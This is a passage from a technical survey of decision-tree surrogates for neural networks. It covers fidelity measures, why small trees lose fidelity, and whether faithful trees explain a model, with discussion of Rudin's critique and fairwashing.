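randomly drawn inputs without exception, its fidelity is at least $1-\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For ten yes-or-no features there are 16,000 ways to fill in a tree with three tests and four leaves. Guaranteeing 95% fidelity with 95% probability then takes 254 inputs. Ozaki and colleagues extend this kind of guarantee to trees that disagree with the model on a few of the sampled inputs, and use it to extract trees from language models. The guarantee covers only inputs from the distribution that supplied the sample.

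A modest shift in the inputs can greatly reduce a tree's fidelity. Suppose a tree agrees with the network on every applicant except self-employed people with high incomes, who make up 5% of the total. Its fidelity is 95%. If the lender starts a campaign aimed at this group, and a fifth of all applications now come from the campaign, fidelity falls to 0.8 × 95% = 76%, although neither model has changed. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a general version for prediction errors. If a simplified model is systematically wrong in some region, moving enough of the inputs into that region reveals the error, however well the model did before.

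Eshbaugh's second experiment measured such a change on California house prices. The network and its linear surrogate learned only from the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's $R^2$ against the network was about 0.65 there and at the top of the range, but 0.29 in the lowest tenth.

The surrogate predicted prices better than the network at the top of the range but much worse in the middle. Fidelity was almost the same in both places, so it did not show that the network had become unreliable at the top.

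### Scores near a single case

For a local surrogate, the analyst has to decide how large a neighbourhood to test it in. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, examined the effect of that choice on an artificial problem with two features and two interlocking, crescent-shaped classes. He trained a network with two hidden layers and picked 50 points where its output was close to 0.5. Around each point he drew 3,000 random inputs to fit a logistic surrogate (a weighted sum passed through the logistic curve) and another 4,500 to test it.

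Burger's measure of skill compares the surrogate $g$ with a reference predictor $r$:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{D(g,f)}{D(r,f)}$$

where $D$ is the average squared difference from the network's output. A skill of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no better than the reference, and a negative value means worse. If the reference always predicts the network's average output on the test inputs, skill equals $R^2$. Burger used the average over the inputs for fitting, which is nearly the same for the neighbourhood as a whole.

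| Distance from the case | Share of test inputs | Squared difference | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.795 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 | 0.742 |

The surrogate was least faithful near the case it was meant to explain, and the overall score did not reflect this because most of the test inputs were far from that case. Across the 50 cases explained, the surrogate's probability at the case itself differed from the network's by 0.19 on average. All 50 lay on the network's decision boundary, where the network is hardest to match with a simple surrogate, so the gap might be smaller for other cases.

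Using a reference also helps when one answer is rare. In the earlier example with 50 approvals, the single leaf that refuses everyone disagrees with the network on 5% of applicants, while the real tree disagrees on 3%. With the single leaf as the reference, the real tree's skill is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, a much more modest score than its 97% fidelity.

### Impossible inputs

Black-box access lets an analyst test fidelity on as many invented inputs as needed, but some of them may describe people who could not exist. Burger took 250 records from US census data, generated similar inputs using five numerical features, and checked them against physical limits such as an age of at least zero. When he added independent random noise to each feature, 72.9% of the generated inputs broke a limit. Preserving the correlations between features did not reduce this share, which was 73.2%.

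Most of the impossible values were negative capital gains or losses. Many people have zero for both, and symmetric noise makes each negative half the time, so these people have a three in four chance of getting at least one negative value. Drawing whole records from the 150 nearest real ones produced no impossible values.

LIME's own sampling did much better on this test in a separate experiment with six features. Only 0.2% of its inputs were impossible, largely because just two features, age and weekly working hours, were numerical. But a program that detects unusual records flagged 36% of LIME's inputs, compared with 10% of real records that weren't used to train it.

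Invented inputs of this kind do not necessarily make a surrogate unfaithful, and an analyst may want to know how a network handles strange data. But a high fidelity score on them is weak evidence that the surrogate matches the network on real applicants. Burger recommends reporting the validity of the inputs separately from fidelity. His experiments cover only two-class problems with small artificial or tabular data sets.

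### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Testing on real inputs kept out of training avoids impossible cases, but those inputs usually resemble the training data. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether simplified models of Transformers, the networks behind most language models, remain faithful on new kinds of data. A Transformer reads a sequence, and its "attention" determines how much each earlier symbol affects the next prediction.

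They first trained small Transformers to predict the correct closing bracket, using 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten levels deep. They then simplified the attention in one layer, either by keeping only the main directions in which its internal values vary or by grouping similar values into clusters, and compared the simplified model's predictions with the original's.

On new strings with familiar arrangements of brackets, a simplified model with only four dimensions made almost exactly the same predictions as the original network. On unfamiliar arrangements, the network was still nearly always right, but the simplified model often made different predictions, so someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated the network.

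Another simplification, which put all the attention on a single earlier symbol, had the opposite fault. It was faithful on unfamiliar arrangements but not on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where it did slightly better than the network. A simplification can therefore match the network on one kind of new data but not on another.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger Transformers trained on Java programs. Simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for predictions that require copying an earlier word. For these, simplifying one attention component cut agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on one of the other languages. They found no clear gap on more deeply nested Java programs, perhaps because the surrounding code also helps indicate which bracket comes next.

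One likely cause is that the simplification keeps whatever matters most on the data used to make it. A feature that the network needs only for unusual inputs may explain little of the variation in that data, so the simplification omits it. Including more varied data might help in some cases. The experiments did not include decision trees, but the same problem could arise there, because a greedy tree algorithm also chooses its splits by how much they matter on the inputs it receives.

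In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers to judge whether a string of brackets is valid. On the training data, checking for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets gave the same answers as checking that the brackets nest properly. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but do not nest properly, some networks followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule.

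A surrogate that only counted brackets would match a network that follows the nesting rule on nearly every familiar string but on almost none of the new ones. Tests on familiar strings could not reveal the difference. Patterns inside the networks did help predict which rule each network would follow, though some of those patterns worked against the rule they predicted.

An analyst with black-box access can look for such failures by creating inputs for which plausible rules give different outputs. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks develop during training, recommends similar tests that change the data so that the supposed mechanism still works but possible shortcuts do not. For the lender, that might mean testing inputs that combine high income with high debt, if the two rarely occur together in the records.

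### Same outputs or same reasons

All the scores so far measure external fidelity, which is agreement between two models' outputs. Internal fidelity is agreement in how the models reach those outputs. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, trace the distinction to earlier work by Messalas and colleagues and note that internal fidelity is much harder to assess.

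The usual test ranks the features by their importance to each model and compares the two rankings. Kendall's $\tau$, a common measure, looks at every pair of features:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of features, $C$ is the number of pairs that both models rank in the same order, and $D$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1.

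Figures from Li's paper on simulated credit scores show how the measure works. Several models learned to predict the same score from four features, and a standard method, SHAP, estimated how much each feature contributed:

| Feature | Neural network | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Recent credit inquiries | 36.5 | 35.6 |
| Length of credit history | 30.5 | 27.7 |
| Share of credit in use | 23.8 | 22.7 |
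| Missed payments | 23.4 | 22.9 |

The two models put five of the six pairs in the same order and reverse the last two features, so $\tau$ is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Those two features are nearly tied, so $\tau$ makes the difference in reasoning look larger than it is.

The test has other weaknesses. A small tree that tests two of 40 features gives the other 38 an importance of zero, so most of its ranking is tied. The network's ranking also depends on the method used to estimate importance. And two models can rank features identically but use them differently, for instance if both rank debt first but one refuses applicants with debts above 10,000 and the other refuses those with debts above 20,000.

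Even so, importance scores can reveal differences that output scores miss. Burger fitted several local surrogates to the same random forest for each of 250 people, changing only how he sampled the inputs. When he shuffled the values within features, which breaks the links between them, the most important feature changed in 16% to 20% of cases, compared with 8% when he drew a fresh sample without shuffling. All these surrogates matched the forest almost equally well, with average squared differences between 0.0064 and 0.0066, so external fidelity gave no reason to prefer one list of important features to another.

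*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a similar split for much larger models. It examines whether researchers can study an open language model in place of a closed one, and distinguishes agreement in predictions, input importance, and internal mechanisms. Across four classification tasks, models with similar predictions and internal representations could still differ sharply in which parts of the input affected their answers. The surrogates were large networks, so these results do not show how often small decision trees have the same fault.

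## Why small trees lose fidelity

A tree gives one answer in each leaf, so limiting the number of leaves limits how closely the tree can follow the boundary between the network's answers. How much fidelity is lost depends on the shape of that boundary, the tests the tree may use and the inputs that matter. Two leaves are enough for some networks, but even a thousand do hardly better than guessing for others.

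### A diagonal boundary

Suppose a network takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and outputs "yes" when $x_1+x_2$ exceeds 1. Its decision boundary is a diagonal of the unit square. A tree with axis-aligned splits can cut the square only vertically or horizontally, so it has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

One such tree cuts the square into $m$ columns of equal width and splits each column once, at the height where the diagonal crosses its middle. With 25 columns, for example, the column from $x_1=0.36$ to $x_1=0.40$ gets the answer "yes" when $x_2$ is above 0.62. In each column the tree and the network disagree on two small triangles, each $1/(2m)$ wide and $1/(2m)$ high. The total area of disagreement is

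$$m\times 2\times\frac12\left(\frac{1}{2m}\right)^2=\frac{1}{4m}$$

| Columns | Leaves | Disagreement | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 10 | 5% | 95% |
| 25 | 50 | 1% | 99% |
| 250 | 500 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Cutting the disagreement to a tenth takes ten times as many leaves, and no other arrangement of single-feature tests does better than the columns. If the diagonal crosses a leaf over a horizontal distance $s$, it also falls by $s$, so the leaf contains a triangle of area $s^2/2$ on each side of the line. The leaf gives the same answer for both triangles, so it is wrong on at least one. The distances for all $L$ leaves add up to 1, and the total area of one triangle per leaf is smallest when the distances are equal. The disagreement is therefore at least $1/(2L)$, which is exactly what the columns achieve.

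A single oblique split, "is $x_1+x_2$ above 1?", copies the network perfectly with two leaves. Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg also contrast a staircase with a slanted cut in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*. They add that an oblique tree may contain more information even with fewer leaves, because each test is more complex.

Good oblique splits are also harder to find. With $n$ examples and $d$ features, there are at most $n\cdot d$ different axis-aligned splits, so a program can try them all, but there are up to $2^d\binom{n}{d}$ oblique ones. For 1,000 examples and ten features, the limits are 10,000 axis-aligned splits and about 2.7 × 10²⁶ oblique ones. Finding the oblique split with the fewest errors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on all large cases. Murthy and colleagues' program instead adjusts a split step by step and makes random jumps when small changes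 stop improving it. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) describes a compromise that limits each test to two features, so its boundary can be plotted for a reader.

### Parity

Each extra leaf can improve a tree's fit to a diagonal boundary, but extra leaves may not help with a parity function. A parity function, such as the one in DeepRED's XOR experiment, takes $d$ bits and returns whether the number of ones is odd.

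Suppose a path in the tree tests all but one of the $d$ bits. Flipping the remaining bit changes the network's output, so if all inputs are equally likely, the leaf is right for exactly half of the inputs that reach it. The same is true if the path omits several bits. A tree that omits at least one bit on every path therefore agrees with the network on exactly half of all inputs, whichever bits it tests. An exact tree has to test every bit on every path, which takes $2^d$ leaves.

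A leaf that tests every bit covers only one input, so a tree with $L$ leaves has a fidelity of at most $1/2+L/2^{d+1}$. With 20 bits, an exact tree needs 1,048,576 leaves, and a tree with 1,000 leaves cannot exceed 50.05% fidelity.

A network can compute the same function with one hidden layer of $d$ ReLUs. If $s$ is the number of ones and $r(z)=\max(0,z)$, the output is

$$r(s)-2r(s-1)+2r(s-2)-\dots$$

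This sum rises to 1 when $s$ is 1, returns to 0 when $s$ is 2, and continues to alternate. For three ones it gives 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. Twenty hidden units can therefore compute the same function as a tree with about a million leaves, because the network adds up the bits before computing its output, while the tree needs a separate branch for every combination.

Other kinds of model avoid this repetition. A tree with oblique splits on the number of ones needs only 21 leaves for 20 bits. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) point to decision diagrams, which resemble trees but allow branches to rejoin. For parity, a diagram needs at most two nodes per bit, one for "odd so far" and one for "even so far", which makes 39 nodes for 20 bits.

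A network trained on loan records is unlikely to compute parity, but less artificial networks can also require very large trees when they repeat a computation. *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) considers networks that repeatedly update every point of a graph by the same rule. It proves that even if the rule is a simple tree, a fixed number of repetitions can produce a function that no tree of polynomial size represents.

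### When a fixed depth is enough

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask in general which yes-or-no functions shallow trees can approximate. Let $c$ be the function to copy, such as a network's decisions, and let $\mathcal H$ be the family of tests the tree may use. For inputs from a distribution $P$, they define the depth needed to keep disagreement within $\varepsilon$ as

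$$\text{depth}(\varepsilon\mid P)=\min\bigl\{\text{depth}(T):\ \Pr_{x\sim P}[T(x)\neq c(x)]\le\varepsilon\bigr\}$$

where $T$ ranges over trees that use only tests from $\mathcal H$. Their definitions are:

- The function is approximable if this depth is finite for every $P$ and every $\varepsilon$ above zero.
- It is interpretable if a single formula $f(\varepsilon)$ limits the depth for every $P$, at least once $\varepsilon$ is small enough. How small may depend on $P$.
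- It is uniformly interpretable if the limit holds for every $P$ and every $\varepsilon$.

Bressan and colleagues prove that every function falls into one of three cases: trees cannot approximate it, they can but no formula limits the depth, or one constant depth is enough for every distribution and every fidelity below 100%. This rules out intermediate cases in which a formula limits the depth but the limit rises with the required fidelity. The result requires a family of tests with a finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a limit to how many points the tests can separate in every possible way. Single-feature tests and oblique tests both meet this condition when the number of features is fixed.

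The proof has two cases, depending on whether some depth $d$ is always enough to do slightly better than guessing, whatever the distribution. If such a $d$ exists, the majority vote of a fixed number of these trees is right almost everywhere. The vote can be turned into one tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. The combined tree's depth is $d$ times the number of voting trees, which does not depend on $\varepsilon$. If no such $d$ exists, one can mix increasingly hard distributions into a single distribution for which any proposed formula fails.

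With single-feature tests, the diagonal belongs to the middle case. On evenly spread inputs, the depth grows slowly, and the tree with 500 leaves needs only nine tests on its longest path. But if all the inputs lie within 0.001 above or below the diagonal, the same tree's fidelity falls from 99.9% to about 62.5%, and it approaches 50% as the inputs move closer to the line. Adding leaves raises fidelity, but inputs even closer to the line lower it again, so no depth is enough for every distribution. With oblique tests, a depth of one is always enough.

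A small tree can match a network more closely when no inputs fall near the decision boundary. Bressan and colleagues give the example of a disc, which oblique trees can approximate, but not with a limited depth. If no inputs fall within a margin around the disc, a polygon with a limited number of sides separates the two classes, and a tree of fixed depth can represent that polygon. For the diagonal boundary, a margin of 0.01 above and below would let a tree with single-feature splits and 100 leaves match the network exactly.

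An analyst cannot determine from the theorem whether a small tree will match a particular trained network, because the constant depth can be very large. Parity on 20 bits counts as uniformly interpretable because a depth of 20 is always enough, but the tree has over a million leaves. Any function with a finite number of possible inputs is uniformly interpretable if the tests can distinguish the inputs, because a deep enough tree can give each input its own leaf. That includes every network that runs on a digital computer with inputs of fixed size. The theorem also concerns only whether a tree exists, and Bressan and colleagues leave aside how much data or computation it takes to find one.

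### Finding and checking a faithful tree

An analyst who can query the network still has no fast general method for finding the smallest tree. *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* (2023) proves that this is hard even when an algorithm can query the function on any input and a small exact tree is known to exist. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) extends the result to algorithms that may return a tree several times larger than necessary. Low fidelity may therefore mean that the algorithm missed a better tree of the same size.

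Checking a tree for exact agreement can be just as hard. Vidal and Ferry report that deciding whether a single tree is equivalent to a tree ensemble is NP-hard. An ensemble's answer depends on a combination of leaves, one from each of its trees, and ten trees with eight leaves each have about a billion combinations. Comparing two single trees is easy because a program only has to check, for each pair of leaves, one from each tree, whether an input could reach both and get different answers. Two trees with 100 leaves each have only 10,000 such pairs.

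*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) presents an algorithm for finding the smallest decision tree that behaves exactly like a given ensemble. The paper proves that this problem is NP-hard, whether size is measured by depth or by number of leaves. NP-hardness describes the worst case, but the algorithm found the smallest tree for many practical data sets. The paper also shows that the smallest tree's depth never exceeds the combined depth of the ensemble's trees.

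For neural networks, checking whether a tree matches the network exactly is hard even if the tree has a single leaf. A small network can evaluate a logical formula on yes-or-no inputs. A one-leaf tree that always answers "no" matches this network only if no input makes the formula true, and deciding whether such an input exists is a standard hard problem. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, observe that, in general, only probing the inputs can reveal where a post-hoc explanation departs from the system and by how much. Vidal and Ferry suggest requiring exact agreement only for plausible inputs, such as those in regions that contain data.

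### How fidelity grew with size

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) measured what larger trees gain in practice. They trained networks to steer five simulated drones on a 20-by-20 grid. The drones had to capture three targets without colliding, and could send one another any of 128 messages. Farooq and Iqbal then used an ordinary tree-learning program to fit a tree for each drone to 100,000 of the networks' decisions, and measured fidelity on 20,000 others.

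They also used the trees to build a formal model of the drones and checked it for 18 properties, such as a collision probability of at most 1%.

| Maximum depth | Internal nodes per drone | Fidelity | Properties satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | not reported | 91.2% | not reported |
| 12 | not reported | 95.4% | not reported |
| 15 | about 1,800 | 97.9% | 16 of 18 |
| 20 | about 4,200 | 98.3% | 16 of 18 |

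Going from depth 15 to 20 more than doubled the size of the tree but reduced disagreement only from 2.1% to 1.7%. On the diagonal, where disagreement is inversely proportional to tree size, it would have fallen to about 0.9%. The 0.4-point gain is also smaller than the variation between training runs, which was 1.2 points at depth 15. One possible cause is a shortage of examples, since the average leaf received about 56 at depth 15 and 24 at depth 20. The deeper trees satisfied no more properties than the shallower ones and made the process 71% slower.

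Even at 2.1% disagreement, a drone's tree and network would choose different actions about four times in an episode that runs the full 200 steps. In 10,000 simulated episodes, the networks captured all the targets 48.2% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the tree-based model. Collision rates were closer, at 0.2% and 0.3%. Farooq and Iqbal found that 68% of the disagreements occurred in crowded areas but only 7% when two drones were close to colliding, so the safety results depended on where the trees and networks disagreed as well as how often.

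Better features improved fidelity much more than extra depth did. With only the 14 raw observations, such as position and velocity, trees of depth 15 reached 78.2% fidelity. Adding features such as the distance to the nearest target raised this to 89.4%, features describing the messages raised it to 94.7%, and features describing progress on the task raised it to 97.9%. Some of this gain came from extra information, because the raw observations left out the messages that the networks received. But a distance feature also replaces many separate tests on coordinates, much as an oblique split replaces a staircase of single-feature splits.

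A small surrogate can be more faithful than a much larger one. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) compares surrogates for a network that chooses how to switch connections in a power grid. A tree with 100 leaves chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, while a random forest with 190,628 nodes did so in 63.3%. When a match among the top three actions was enough, the tree reached 99.9%.

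The arrangement of the nodes also matters. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) compared full soft trees with asymmetric trees, which add tests only where needed. Given enough nodes, the asymmetric trees came closer to the network's performance than full trees of the same size.

### Pixels and words

The drones' features had clear meanings, and a test on a single feature could separate many cases. A test on a single pixel is much less useful, because moving an object slightly changes which pixels it covers and may change the test's result even though the picture shows the same thing. Networks avoid this problem by combining pixels into patterns before they classify the image.

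Suppose a network checks 20 separate pairs of neighbouring pixels and outputs "yes" if both pixels in any pair are dark. The network needs one hidden unit per pair, but an exact tree that tests one pixel at a time needs more than a million leaves. Before the tree can output "no", it must test a light pixel in every pair. There are 2²⁰ ways for exactly one pixel in each pair to be light, and each needs its own leaf. If the tree could test a whole pair at once, 21 leaves would be enough.

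When the inputs are texts, a test for one word sends nearly all of them down the same branch, because most words are absent from most texts. If a word occurs in 1% of texts, the other 99% still need further tests. A long path may then list only words that a text does not contain. A single word can also be misleading, as "good" is in "not good".

One remedy is to give the tree larger units to test. Frosst and Hinton's filters test weighted sums of pixels, and Mouton and Davel's trees test hidden units. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) divides one image into segments of similar neighbouring pixels, creates many versions of the image with different segments covered, and records the network's probabilities for several classes. It then fits one local surrogate tree that predicts all of these probabilities from which segments are visible, and deepens the tree until it reaches a chosen fidelity.

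A photograph of a dog divided into 11 segments has only 2,048 versions, because each segment is either shown or covered. A tree with 2,048 leaves can therefore match the network exactly on all of them. Sokol and Flach can also make a smaller tree exact for one version per leaf. For each leaf, they find the version with the fewest covered segments that reaches it, and set the leaf's value to the network's output for that version. The tree may still be wrong about other versions that reach the same leaf, and it describes the network's behavior only on this photograph.

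The result also depends on how the analyst covers a segment. The network gave the original photograph an 83% probability of showing an Eskimo dog. When Sokol and Flach covered all but one segment, each with its own average colour, the probability was 77%. When they used black instead, it fell to 9%, and the network's top prediction became a Siberian husky. Average colours can leave outlines visible, while black adds shapes that were not in the photograph, so neither simply removes information. Text is easier to handle because many text classifiers accept inputs of any length, so an analyst can delete a word outright.

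## Whether a faithful tree explains the network

A tree can match a network's answers on almost every case without establishing how the network reached them. The inventors of two extraction methods disagree about this when they describe their own trees. Bastani and colleagues write that a tree that approximates a model well "mirrors the computation" the model performs. Frosst and Hinton write that their tree copies the network's input-output function but "works in a completely different way".

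### Same answers, different workings

Frosst and Hinton describe the computation itself more accurately. A network builds features out of other features, layer by layer, while a tree makes a sequence of decisions. Parity is an extreme case, where the network adds up the bits and an exact tree lists every combination. Both give the same output for every input, but no one could tell from the tree that the network adds up the bits.

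Bastani and colleagues' claim can still be true in a weaker sense. If a tree and a network agree on every possible input, any change to an applicant's debt that alters one model's answer also alters the other's. The tree then correctly shows which features the network's answers depend on, but not the steps the network takes from input to answer.

High fidelity on real applicants does not establish even this much, because real records contain only some of the possible feature combinations. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove in *How do I fool you?* that a surrogate with perfect fidelity can use a different feature from the model it copies. Their proof needs only two features that always go together.

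Suppose all of a lender's foreign-born applicants live in one district, and nobody else from that district applies. The network rejects foreign-born applicants, and the tree rejects applicants from the district. The two models agree on every applicant, so the tree's fidelity is 100%. They would disagree about a native-born applicant from the district, but the records contain none. An analyst with black-box access can invent such an applicant and run the network on that case.

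How much a tree can support therefore depends on the conclusion:

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The network will probably refuse an applicant like this one | High fidelity on similar applicants |
| The network's answer depends on debt | Queries that change debt and keep the other features fixed |
| The network combines income and debt in a hidden unit | A study of the weights and hidden units |

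### The case against copies

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that surrogates are the wrong tool when a decision can seriously affect someone's life. If a surrogate agrees with the original model on 90% of cases, a tenth of its explanations are incorrect, and a reader who cannot tell which ones has no reason to trust any of them. If a surrogate that people could read matched the model perfectly, they could use it instead of the original.

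The point about perfect copies holds for an organisation that owns the network and can replace it. In practice, the organisation rarely faces that choice, because exact copies tend to be unreadable. An outside auditor cannot replace a lender's network, so even a perfect copy would be useful to them.

The point about imperfect copies depends on whether the reader can find the errors. Checking a case means running both the tree and the network on it and comparing their outputs, which a loan applicant who receives only a printed path through the tree cannot do.

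A more important fault, according to Rudin, is that a copy may use completely different features from the original even when its answers are almost identical. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that race had an effect even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, and COMPAS does not seem to be linear, so race may have helped the linear model approximate a curve that it could not represent. Rudin claims only that ProPublica's model could not settle whether COMPAS depends on race.

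Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. A fidelity score can support a trend such as "The network usually refuses applicants with debts above 10,000", but not an explanation such as "The network refused you because of your debt".

She mainly recommends using a readable model from the start. She argues that when the features are meaningful, as in most tables of records, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones. For example, a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A surrogate also gives engineers a second model to troubleshoot.

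The recommendation is harder to apply to images, where Rudin grants that deep networks have a large advantage. She still thinks designers can make these networks partly interpretable without losing accuracy.

### Using a tree to audit a model

One reply to Rudin is that a tree can help an auditor find a fault in a model without correctly describing how the model works. Bastani and colleagues give an example, although their model was a random forest, not a neural network. It predicted diabetes risk from patients' diagnoses, prescriptions and demographic details.

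The extracted tree classified patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low-risk for diabetes if they had any of several other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, and as high-risk if they had none. A physician confirmed that these diagnoses had no known connection with diabetes, but suggested that patients who had them were more likely to have seen a doctor in the past year, and that the doctor might have recommended ways to reduce their diabetes risk.

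The records fitted this idea. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with no previous visit to a doctor had a higher risk than those with one visit. The forest had therefore learned a real pattern, but a hospital that used the forest to decide who needed preventive care might withdraw that care from the patients who were benefiting.

Bastani and colleagues identified this possible fault from the tree, then checked that the pattern was present in the forest and in the data. Ranking features by their overall influence, a common alternative, would have missed the problem. None of these diagnoses was among the forest's 40 most influential features, because they matter only within one group of patients.

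The same approach worked on the program that balances a pole on a cart. The best action should not depend on the cart's position, but the extracted tree tested it. Bastani and colleagues think the program learned to rely on position because every simulation started from a similar place, in which case it might fail if the cart started somewhere else.

An auditor who finds a suspicious rule in the tree can test it on the model. Finding none is much less informative, because the tree may omit a feature that the model uses.

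### Surrogates that hide a model's bias

Lakkaraju and Bastani studied how such omissions affect readers. They built a model that used race and gender to make bail decisions, along with three surrogates that agreed with it on 97% to 99% of test cases. The model was a set of readable rules, so they could also show it to people directly. Each of 41 law students saw either the model or one surrogate and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

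| What the students saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, which uses race and gender | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender, past jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with past jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but the differences are very large. The students also knew that the rules showed correlations, not causes. Fidelity did not help them, since the most trusted surrogate had almost the same fidelity score as the least trusted one.

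More access helped. Six other participants could ask for different views of the model, such as separate rules for each race or gender, and only one trusted it.

A surrogate can also make a model's results look more equal than they are. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) measured the gap between two groups in how often they receive a particular prediction. For a model that predicted income from US census records, the gap between men and women was 13 percentage points. A short list of rules that matched the model on 90.8% of cases had a gap of only 5.8 points. On criminal records from Florida, the gap between racial groups was 17 points for the model and 8 for the surrogate, but this surrogate matched the model on only 74.8% of cases, which should make a careful reader suspicious.

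These models were random forests, and Aïvodji and colleagues obtained similar results for a neural network. They also examined explanations for individual women whom the census model had predicted to have a low income. For each of these women, they found a local surrogate that made the same prediction and showed no gap among similar people.

High fidelity limits how much inequality a global surrogate can hide. On the same set of people, the gap between two groups in the surrogate's decisions can differ from the gap in the model's by at most the sum of the two groups' disagreement rates. With 95% fidelity and groups of equal size, the limit is 10 percentage points. If one group makes up only a tenth of the applicants and all the disagreements fall there, the surrogate disagrees with the model on half of that group and can misstate the gap by 50 points.

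A surrogate with perfect fidelity reproduces any unequal results among the people tested, but it can still leave out race even if the network uses it. An auditor who has the network's outputs can calculate the approval rates from them without the surrogate.

In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that misleading surrogates also work for people outside the group they were made for, and that a surrogate made for one model can serve for another. They conclude that detecting such surrogates will be difficult in practice.

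They propose measuring the risk instead, by calculating how much unfairness varies among all high-fidelity surrogates. If a lender presents a surrogate with an unfairness gap of 2 points, but equally faithful surrogates have gaps of up to 15, the lender's surrogate provides very little evidence about the network's fairness.

### Stating where the tree is wrong

Another reply to Rudin is to publish a tree together with its known errors, such as the fidelity of each leaf. The lender's tree, for example, had three leaves with fidelities between 80% and 99%. Applicants can tell from their leaf's fidelity whether their own explanation is likely to be wrong. They cannot tell this from the overall fidelity, which is therefore open to Rudin's objection. If the lender stops using the weakest leaf, the other two still cover 80% of applicants, with a combined fidelity of 98.5%.

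The remaining 20% of applicants, who have higher incomes and high debts, then get no explanation. The network refuses most of them, so many will want one. A leaf's fidelity is also an average, so the rule for high debts might match the network for nearly all employees and fail for most of the self-employed.

The lender could instead run both models on every applicant and give out the tree's path only when their answers match. No applicant would then receive a path that leads to a different answer from the network's. But this doesn't address Rudin's more important objection, that a tree can match the network's answers while using different features. In the example of the foreign-born applicants, the two models always agree, but every refused applicant's path names the district when the network's decision depended on place of birth.

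### Surrogates as toy models

A philosophical defence of surrogates starts from the fact that scientists learn a great deal from models they know to be false. To derive Boyle's law, for example, they treat gas molecules as infinitely small and assume they never collide. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez asks whether small trees and rule lists can help people understand a network in the same way.

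He finds that the comparison holds only in part. Scientists make some simplifications because a full calculation is too hard, and they expect to restore the missing detail later. Restoring all the missing detail to a surrogate would only produce the original network. Other scientific simplifications leave out causes that make no difference to the result and keep the ones that do. Surrogates do not reliably do this, because many surrogates can be equally accurate while using different features. A toy model in science also describes the same part of the world as the full model, whereas a surrogate describes another model.

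Páez therefore judges a surrogate by what people can do with it. On this view, people understand a network if they can use it successfully and predict what it would do with different input. The surrogate has to approximate the network reasonably well, and user tests have to show that its intended readers can understand it.

Whether a tree is good enough depends on the reader. A developer may want to find errors, while a patient may want to know which changes would lower their predicted risk. Páez thinks patients would benefit most from the diabetes tree, because it shows how lower cholesterol and less smoking together affect the classification.

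This is a good answer to the complaint that a surrogate with any errors is useless, but it sets a stricter test than an ordinary fidelity score. A smoker who wants to know the effect of quitting needs the tree to match the model's prediction for them after they quit, and an ordinary fidelity score measures agreement on patients as they are now.

Bastani and colleagues checked four inferences of this kind, about the diabetes model's predictions and the effects of changes such as giving up smoking. They worked out the correct answers from the forest. The tree gave the correct answer to all four questions, and a rule list to three. Four questions are too few to show how often a patient could rely on the tree.

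Even a correct inference about the model may be bad advice. According to the diabetes tree, some patients would move from high to low risk if they got a fungal nail infection. Páez acknowledges that surrogates do not provide causal information, but sees the correlations they show as a starting point for finding it.

### What readers make of a tree

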